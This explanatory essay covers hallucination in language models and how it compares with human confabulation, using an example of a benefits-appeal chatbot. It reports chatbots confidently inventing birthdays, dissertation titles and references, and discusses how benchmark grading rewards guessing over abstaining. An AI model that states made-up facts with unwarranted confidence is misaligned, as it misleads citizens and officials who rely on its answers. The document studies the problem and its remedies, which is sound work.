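# Hallucination in language models, human confabulation, and the case for caution in public administration

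## What does it mean to say that a language model hallucinates?

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is and uses those estimates to write. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and public bodies now use these models to advise citizens, prepare policy and support decisions. The models sometimes produce false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. Many researchers think this is closer to confabulation, the clinical term for a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive, usually to fill a gap in memory.

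Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two examples of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, three popular chatbots each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, and one also wrongly said the degree was from Harvard.

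### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns a user's question into a string of tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the string and calculates again, until it picks a marker that ends the answer. A setting called temperature affects how it picks. The clinical neuroscientists de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that a low temperature keeps the model to high-probability choices, while a high one brings more variety and more risk of error.

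Suppose a benefit gives claimants 30 days to appeal against a refusal, and a claimant asks a chatbot how long she has. The program easily produces the opening words, "You have", and then has to pick a number. If the rule appeared many times in the training text, "30" may get nearly all the probability. If the rule was rare or absent, the probability may be spread over 14, 28, 30 and 60, which are all common in sentences about appeals, and the program will still pick one. The answer is in good English either way, and its wording doesn't show how the probability was distributed.

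The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs the program on a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the text that actually occurs. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. In post-training, the developers adjust the base model to give useful and acceptable answers, for example by using people's ratings of its answers. They often want to reduce false statements too, and Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that have done so, although the usual ways of scoring models also reward guessing over giving no answer.

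In *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), Shao expects hallucinations to persist for as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues don't think next-token prediction is the main cause. People also produce one word at a time, and the mathematical argument in their paper applies to any program fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whatever order it writes in. They think it matters more whether the facts in question follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday missing from the training data can't be inferred from the rest of it, and administrative deadlines seem more like birthdays in this respect.

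This is why fluent prose is poor evidence that a model knows its subject. A person who writes easily and specifically about appeal procedures has probably dealt with some, and readers are used to drawing that inference, but it fails with a model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) points out that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output is fluent and fluency doesn't help readers tell accurate outputs from hallucinated ones. Shao suspects that the authoritative tone also invites trust, but treats that as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

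### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, with no sign of doubt. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations more briefly as "plausible falsehoods". The condition about doubt comes from Kim and colleagues, who count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence here refers only to the wording, not to an inner state. They include this condition because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check. Under this definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is "I am not sure, but maybe 60 days", even if 60 is wrong.

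Jokes and requested fiction are not hallucinations either. The language blog Grammarphobia (2023) quotes an example from the *New York Times*, in which a chatbot reports that Mark Twain's celebrated jumping frog could talk as well as jump. This is a hallucination because it misreports what Twain wrote, but the same sentence would be fine in a new frog story that the user had asked for.

Copied errors are harder to classify. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. Shao counts this as a hallucination, and a reader of the summary could not have told the difference. But De Boer and colleagues regard a model that repeats an error from its training data as merely misinformed, because it has not invented anything to fill a gap. The distinction is worth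 keeping because better sources fix a copied misconception but may not stop a model from inventing a deadline.

A model whose training text ends last year may give last year's benefit rate. That answer is outdated but not hallucinated, because the rate was once correct and someone could trace it to a document. If the model instead produces a rate for this year that no document ever contained, it has hallucinated.

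A reasoning slip starts from the right facts. A model might give the 30-day rule correctly, count forward from 15 March and arrive at 16 April instead of 14 April. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. An agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button that doesn't exist is hallucinating, while one that understands the page correctly but chooses a bad action has made a planning error. The distinction is imperfect, since the miscounted date is also a false statement, but it helps identify where the error occurred.

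Liu and colleagues would narrow the term further, to errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They exclude cases where the model may carry some signal of its own uncertainty but training has pushed it towards sounding sure. This definition may well be useful to engineers who can inspect the model, but a claimant or caseworker sees only the answer and so can apply only the test by wording.

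### False by what standard?

Whether a statement counts as false or unsupported depends on what it is checked against. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is given a passage listing Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and then asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct.

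They address this by making three choices explicit: the reference (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it available to the model, and a rule for which source to follow when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

Faithfulness and factuality differ in what an answer is checked against. An answer is unfaithful if it departs from the source it was meant to follow, and unfactual if it is wrong about the world. In ordinary office work, an answer can have one fault without the other. A summary of superseded guidance may be faithful to the guidance but misstate the current law. A summary of a case file may include a true detail that appears nowhere in the file, which is a problem for an official who must decide on the file alone.

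Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) illustrates the intrinsic kind with a news article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the article. If the summary instead added a price that the article never mentioned, that would be extrinsic in the older sense, because the article does not support the price, even though it may be true. Kalai and colleagues and Cossio now use "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with the training data or with reality, so a figure for "extrinsic hallucinations" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author used.

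### Where the word came from

Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, traces the use of "hallucination" in computing to a 1982 Cambridge doctoral thesis, Tait's *Automatic summarising of English texts*. Tait used the phrase "the hallucination of matches" for a fault in an earlier program, FRUMP, which matched incoming text to its stock expectations regardless of what the text contained. Tait's complaint still applies. The program was fragile because it gave no indication of difficulty, and Tait thought it would probably be better for it to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

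In work on images, "hallucination" had a more positive meaning. Eric Mjolsness used it in 1985 for a network that produced clean fingerprint-like patterns from random input, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for the pixels their program added to sharpen blurred pictures of faces. These systems were designed to hallucinate, and the word covered all of their output, good and bad.

In work on text, "hallucination" came to mean an error. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 of models that hallucinated plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs, and machine translation researchers soon applied the word to fluent translations that had little to do with the original. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave the standard definition as generated text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". It defended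 borrowing the term from psychology by arguing that such text, like a hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 brought the word to the general public. The Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense and made "hallucinate" its word of the year (University of Cambridge, 2023). *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) concluded that the term still had no consistent definition, after a search of fourteen databases for the decade to October 2023 found 333 records that defined it. An audit by Kim and colleagues in 2026 shows that researchers remain divided.

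Psychiatrists objected for a different reason: in their field a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice when nobody is speaking, and a language model perceives nothing. Emsley (2023), *ChatGPT*, is an editorial by the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, who had asked the chatbot for literature on one brain region and antipsychotic treatment. Emsley could not trace three of the five references it supplied, and another was about something else. Emsley wrote that these were "fabrications and falsifications", not false perceptions.

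Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo add that the metaphor may stigmatize people who do hallucinate, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share this worry in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* and prefer the term "AI misinformation".

The critics are right about perception, and Kalai and colleagues concede this. De Boer and colleagues allow a partial exception for speech-recognition programs that insert words into a transcript when nobody has spoken. Those programs do take in sound, but they resemble a person hallucinating only in their behaviour, not in any experience. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, although "confabulation" and several others have been proposed to replace it.

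### One question, three answers

The claimant in the earlier example has 30 days to appeal. The chatbot might answer, "You have 30 days from the date on your decision letter." That is correct, but if the model's probability was scattered over four numbers, it was also lucky. It might answer, "You have 60 days from the date on your decision letter." This answer has the same length and tone as the correct one, and a claimant who trusts it and appeals on day 45 is too late. An invented limit of 14 days could instead persuade a claimant on day 20 to give up. Or the chatbot might answer, "I don't know the time limit for this benefit. Your decision letter should give it." This delays the claimant by a minute, but she knows where to find the limit.

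A model abstains when it declines to answer or outputs a statement that it has no answer, such as "I don't know." It can produce that statement like any other string of tokens, and Kim and colleagues observe that models do so increasingly often. Tshilidzi Marwala's claim, in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), that models lack an inherent mechanism for abstaining is therefore too strong. Abstaining can also withhold a correct answer, as it does when the model would have picked 30.

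Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends partly on calibration, the agreement between its confidence and the share of its answers that are right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a well-calibrated weather forecaster, for whom it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, when a calibrated model expresses 80% confidence, in words or in its underlying probabilities, about 80% of those answers are right. Calibration describes the answers as a group, so any one of them may still be wrong. A calibrated model that gives "60" a probability of 0.3 may still firmly state "60 days" in three conversations out of ten. The claimant benefits only if she learns how uncertain the answer is, or if the office has set the system to abstain below some level of confidence.

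Calibration also adds no knowledge. The usual way to supply it is retrieval, in which a search program finds the relevant page of the office's guidance and gives it to the model along with the question, so that the model can take the number from the page. Liu and colleagues find that this substantially reduces hallucination when the answer is a fact in a document. It helps less when the answer has to be inferred, and a model given the right page may still misread it or fail to resolve a conflict between the page and its training. The search may also return superseded guidance or the page for another benefit. If it returns nothing, the model has to rely on its own probabilities, which are spread across different answers, and it may print either "60 days" or "I don't know".

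## Why does a model guess when it does not know?

A model with no good basis for choosing between 30 and 60 days could output "I don't know", but it often prints a number instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that makes false statements about facts with no pattern to them, and that developers then judge the model by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining. They prove theorems for the claim about pretraining, but the claim about tests is an argument about incentives, and the evidence for it is less direct.

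### Errors from error-free training data

Some false statements come from false training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should still make errors even if every training document were true. A program could avoid errors by always printing "I don't know" or by reciting stored documents, but neither would achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text outside the training data. The theorem applies to models that match these probabilities well.

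The proof links writing statements to marking them. Take every plausible statement on some subject and sort them into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues then define a yes-or-no task, "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and half are random picks from all the possible errors. Any language model can do this task, because it gives each statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement valid when its probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The theorem is then:

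error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that get the wrong label, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

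The factor of two comes from the two ways of mislabelling a statement. In the first case, the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, so the rule labels it valid. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task, because all the errors share half of the items equally, so the model outputs it more than twice as often as it appears in the task. In the second case, the model gives a valid statement a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rule labels it an error. If δ is small, all the statements at or below that threshold together get about the same share of the model's output as they have in real text. The valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so errors must make up the rest of that share.

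Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the task, so the misclassification rate is 50%, and doubling it gives 100%. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and δ is zero. The theorem therefore puts the error rate at no less than 99.4%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

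The correction is small here because a question about a birthday has many possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, which makes the correction large enough to cancel the bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

A base model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated, with a large δ. But δ should be small after pretraining, because if it were large, the model could fit the training text better just by scaling all its high probabilities up or down together, and training would normally make so simple an improvement. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some outputs over others.

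### Facts that appear only once

The theorem does not give the misclassification rate. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays contain facts that appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If someone reads birthday notices at random and one in five concerns a person who has appeared only once, then roughly one in five of the next notices will concern somebody new. The share of facts that appear only once is therefore an estimate of how much is missing from the data. The errors that the theorem predicts are about people whose birthdays the model never saw, since it can memorize the birthdays that appeared once.

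In full, the error rate is at least the share of one-offs, minus 2/|E|, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ, where N is the number of training examples. This holds with at least 99% probability. With a million examples, the term with N is about 0.12, which would cut a floor of 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 0.015, which leaves about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of one-offs, so nobody could prove a much higher floor from the same assumptions.

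Those assumptions are strict. Every training example is valid, each question has one right answer with one wording, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher in real conditions, where the data contain errors and a fact can be phrased in many ways. They also assume that each answer is random and independent of the others. If answers are related, the error rate could be lower. For example, if a country allows 30 days for appeals against most of its benefits, a model could get the deadline for a rare benefit right by analogy. The bound applies only to base models and sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot, because post-training may have changed the chatbot's calibration.

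*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments largely confirm the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination. It also raises the case of invented references, for which chatbots are notorious, as Emsley found. Books and articles tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should be one-offs. These inventions don't contradict a lower bound, but they mean that one-off facts can't explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database would be.

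They describe other errors caused by a poor model rather than a missing fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. A model may also err when a problem is too hard to compute, such as breaking a code, or when a question is unlike anything in its training data.

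A model may also repeat a popular misconception. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an incorrect response need not come from random guessing. This limits how many errors abstention can prevent, since a model that has seen the same mistake thousands of times may give it a high probability and so be unlikely to abstain.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain why false statements survive post-training by comparing a model to a student taking an exam. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, an unsure student should always guess. People learn outside school that bluffing can hurt them, but developers judge models mainly by exams.

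Suppose the model's best candidate for the appeal deadline is "30 days", and it is 30% confident in that answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering has an expected score of 0.3, while abstaining scores 0. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

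They then checked how ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention might get 3 or 4 for not helping the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations would get 5 or 6.

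This kind of scoring can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions.

It is less clear how benchmark scores affect a model's behaviour. Kalai and colleagues accept, in a summary for OpenAI's website, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers consider these scores when choosing data, methods and finished models, and so end up favouring models that guess. That is plausible, but they don't trace it through the development of any particular model. The incentive is real, but developers can resist it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini despite its lower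 accuracy.

A more direct test is to change the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models earned some reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included a set of mathematics problems, and it's uncertain how well the result would carry over to ordinary conversation.

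### Confidence targets

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, t, into the question. They would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

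For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above two-thirds confidence. The *Nature* version has the correct figure. With a penalty of 3, answering "30 days" at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to abstain, which always scores 0. The table gives the same calculation for other targets and for a more confident answer.

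| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. The new step here is to tell the model the penalty. A developer can then ask the same model to guess in one setting and hold back in another, and the right target will depend on how much harm an error does. When both OpenAI models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier deficit came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

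Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, most sharply for Grok 4, from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, for example from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro.

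It also helped slightly when there was no penalty, but for that condition the researchers changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This result supports their case less than it first appears to.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Stating the penalty changes when a model should answer, but it doesn't give the model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely put a confidence target in their questions. A claimant won't, so the office that runs the chatbot would have to add one.

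### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that no training method could remove hallucination, because every model must hallucinate on some input. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model's answer and a true answer that a computer could in principle produce. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) conclude that if their proof is correct, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucination rather than eliminate it.

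*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof. It lists all possible models and all possible questions in order, then sets the true answer to the first question to differ from the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question to differ from the second model's, and so on. A computer could produce the resulting set of true answers, and every model gets at least one of them wrong. The paper extends this to infinitely many errors for each model. The formula printed for this step returns to each model only once, but any schedule that returns to every model infinitely often would fix it.

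Their other argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If a language model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, someone could list and correct those answers, and the result would be the procedure Turing ruled out. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

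Neither argument allows for abstention. In the first, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer because it differs from the true one, and in the second the model can answer only yes or no. They prove that no model can answer every question correctly, not that every model must state falsehoods with confidence.

Kalai and colleagues reply on this basis that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have to match the distribution of text. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They add that it can be easier for a model to identify the questions it can't answer than to answer them correctly. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can abstain from every question in Māori, whereas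 a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

The reply refutes the strong claim, but a lookup table with a calculator is far from a useful chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. A public office could have a chatbot that never misstates a deadline if it accepted one that answers very little. To answer more without making such errors, the model would need some way of telling which questions it can answer.

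### Signs of not knowing inside the model

Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognizable concept. The model declines to answer by default, a result Anthropic called counter-intuitive.

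Familiar names can switch off this default refusal. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Michael Jordan, whose name activates "known entity" features that inhibit the refusal. This can cause errors when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. Andrej Karpathy's name, for example, may be familiar enough to activate those features, and the model then makes up an answer.

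According to the summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the researchers checked their findings by suppressing or injecting features and observing the effect, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. The default refusal is therefore well supported for some questions to one model, but it may not hold for others.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found something similar in smaller open models, and their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, describes their interventions in more detail. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the models' activity for components that responded to one group and not the other. One component in the version with two billion parameters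 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

Strengthening the "unknown" component made the small Gemma model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Removing the component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced them only slightly on average, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" component seems to work partly by reducing the attention of later parts of the network to an entity's name, which makes it harder for them to retrieve facts about the entity.

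The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that this kind of self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts about entities. Recognizing a name is also only a crude guide to whether an answer is right. The training text may mention a benefit often but its appeal deadline rarely, and recognizing the benefit's name could then be enough to keep the model from declining a question about the deadline.

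They did find a separate component that tracks uncertainty about the answer itself. Given one right and one wrong answer from the small model, it distinguished them correctly about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This signal is useful, but the model had still answered all of those questions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why a model answers despite such signals. They tested ten open models from five families on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document missing. Just before the model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention. The higher score predicted what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The gap between the two scores also separated answerable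 from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

A small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components, accounted for much of the choice between answering and abstaining. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones, often too weakly to reverse the result. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the abstaining components, wrongly answered cases fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongly declined ones rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effect. The models still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

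Removing the answering components flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although one would expect it to make the models abstain more. The models also became worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. So besides pushing the models to answer, these components carry much of the information about whether there is an answer.

This differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it. The models and methods are different, so both findings may be right. In both cases the network has some information about what it can't answer but guesses anyway. None of this work shows that right-or-wrong grading made this signal too weak to prevent guessing, although that would fit Kalai and colleagues' account.

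Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the signal from the relevant components and decide whether the model should answer. The program chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did on its own, and it cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. It also chose better than the models did on two new sets of questions, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a public office that rents a commercial chatbot will usually not have.

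The study also covers only questions that can't be answered from the information available to the model. The claimant's question is one of these if the office's search program fetches a page without the appeal deadline. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same components would give any warning when the model answers from memory and gets a real deadline wrong.

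## What do people do when they do not know?

People also give false answers when they don't have a true one. Some patients with damaged memories confabulate, describing events that never happened and believing what they say. Healthy people can invent reasons for their own choices or falsely remember details that a question suggested. They also guess, often knowingly, and how often they guess depends a good deal on whether "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

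### Confabulation after brain damage

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe memory loss that leaves most other thinking fairly intact. It results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. C was 61 and drank a bottle of whisky a day. It was August in the early 2000s, but he told the doctors it was December 1976 and he was 42.

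After about ten weeks in a central London hospital, C said he had been there for two days. He said the hospital was on the coast of Essex and that he had been there before on "previous projects". He also said he had worked with chickens, "sorting them out, weighing them". He said he hadn't seen his brother in a long time because his brother had moved abroad, but his brother visited him every week. C's IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that his doctors estimated for him before the illness.

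Several of C's false statements had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, but he had done that job three decades earlier. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) report in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that this is typical. Most confabulations in their studies were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for one particular occasion, and fewer than 5% were bizarre. A listener who doesn't know the patient's life will therefore find them hard to detect. One of their patients, MG, told a radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had brought a friend to the neurology department and that the neurologist had noticed MG had problems too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

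Confabulation can also follow the rupture of an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery wall. The aneurysm is usually in the anterior communicating artery, a short vessel near the base of the frontal lobes, and the bleeding often damages the lower, inner part of those lobes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a 2018 review of patients with such injuries, repeats an older name for the symptom, "honest lying". Some of these patients act on what they say, for example by taking a train to a job they held when they were young.

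### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians have long distinguished provoked confabulations, which come in reply to a question or a memory test, from spontaneous ones. In practice, an examiner can rarely be sure that nothing prompted a remark. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on a false belief. To measure provoked confabulation, they gave patients a list of words to learn and counted the "recalled" words that were not on it.

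Researchers studied 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom met the test for spontaneous confabulation. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm, produced no false words in a word-list test. But one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy. All her children were adults. Another patient, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car, produced 37 false words in the test, where healthy people average about one. She never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Because spontaneous confabulation and false words in the test could each occur without the other, the researchers concluded that they were separate disorders, not a severe and a mild form of the same one.

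False words in a list test are a rather narrow measure of provoked confabulation, and the same group later revised the scheme. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) studied 29 amnesic patients and treated list errors as a separate form. It used "momentary" for false recollections given in conversation or in reply to questions, the form clinicians report most often. In the third form, patients act on their false beliefs. They also produce momentary confabulations, but are disoriented as well. The fourth form, fantastic confabulation, is rare. The paper's one example was a 34-year-old man who said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy.

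Researchers don't use these labels consistently. Kopelman calls C's confabulation spontaneous, although many of the examples are answers to questions. This inconsistency makes it hard to compare theories, since a theory that fits one group of patients may not fit another group with the same label.

### Why patients confabulate

The oldest explanation for confabulation is that patients make something up to fill a gap in memory and avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody has memories of these things, so a patient with a general urge to fill gaps should answer many of the questions. Healthy people answered 0.8 on average, amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically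 significant. But only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, and two of them answered more questions than any healthy person did, so the result doesn't rule out gap-filling in some patients.

Nahum and colleagues did later find that patients with more momentary confabulations were also more inclined to answer such questions. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the competing models, calls the gap-filling theory outdated, which goes too far if momentary confabulation is the most common form. The urge to fill gaps is not equally strong for all questions, though. Kopelman also gave C questions to which the proper answer was "I don't know". C confabulated on five about his own life but only one about general knowledge. The healthy people tested averaged two on each kind.

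More recent theories assume that false memories are not unusual in themselves. Ideas and old memories come to mind all the time, and a healthy brain checks them before the person speaks or acts. The theories disagree about which check fails in people who confabulate.

Schnider (2013) argues in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* that a confabulating patient's brain fails to check whether a memory relates to the present. The thought "I must feed my son" may come from a real memory. In a healthy person, a region at the base of the frontal lobes signals within about 200 to 300 milliseconds that the thought doesn't belong to the current situation, before the person has fully recognized its content. Without that signal, the patient mistakes an old duty for a present one and acts on it, for example by packing a suitcase.

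The main evidence comes from a picture test in the 1996 study. Patients saw a series of 120 pictures, some repeatedly, and had to say which they had already seen in that series. An hour later, the researchers used the same pictures but repeated different ones, and told patients to forget the first round. Every picture was now familiar, so patients had to tell whether they had already seen it in this round or only in the first. False "yes" answers rose more between rounds in every spontaneous confabulator tested than in any other patient or healthy person. Patients who later recovered on this kind of test also stopped confabulating and became oriented again.

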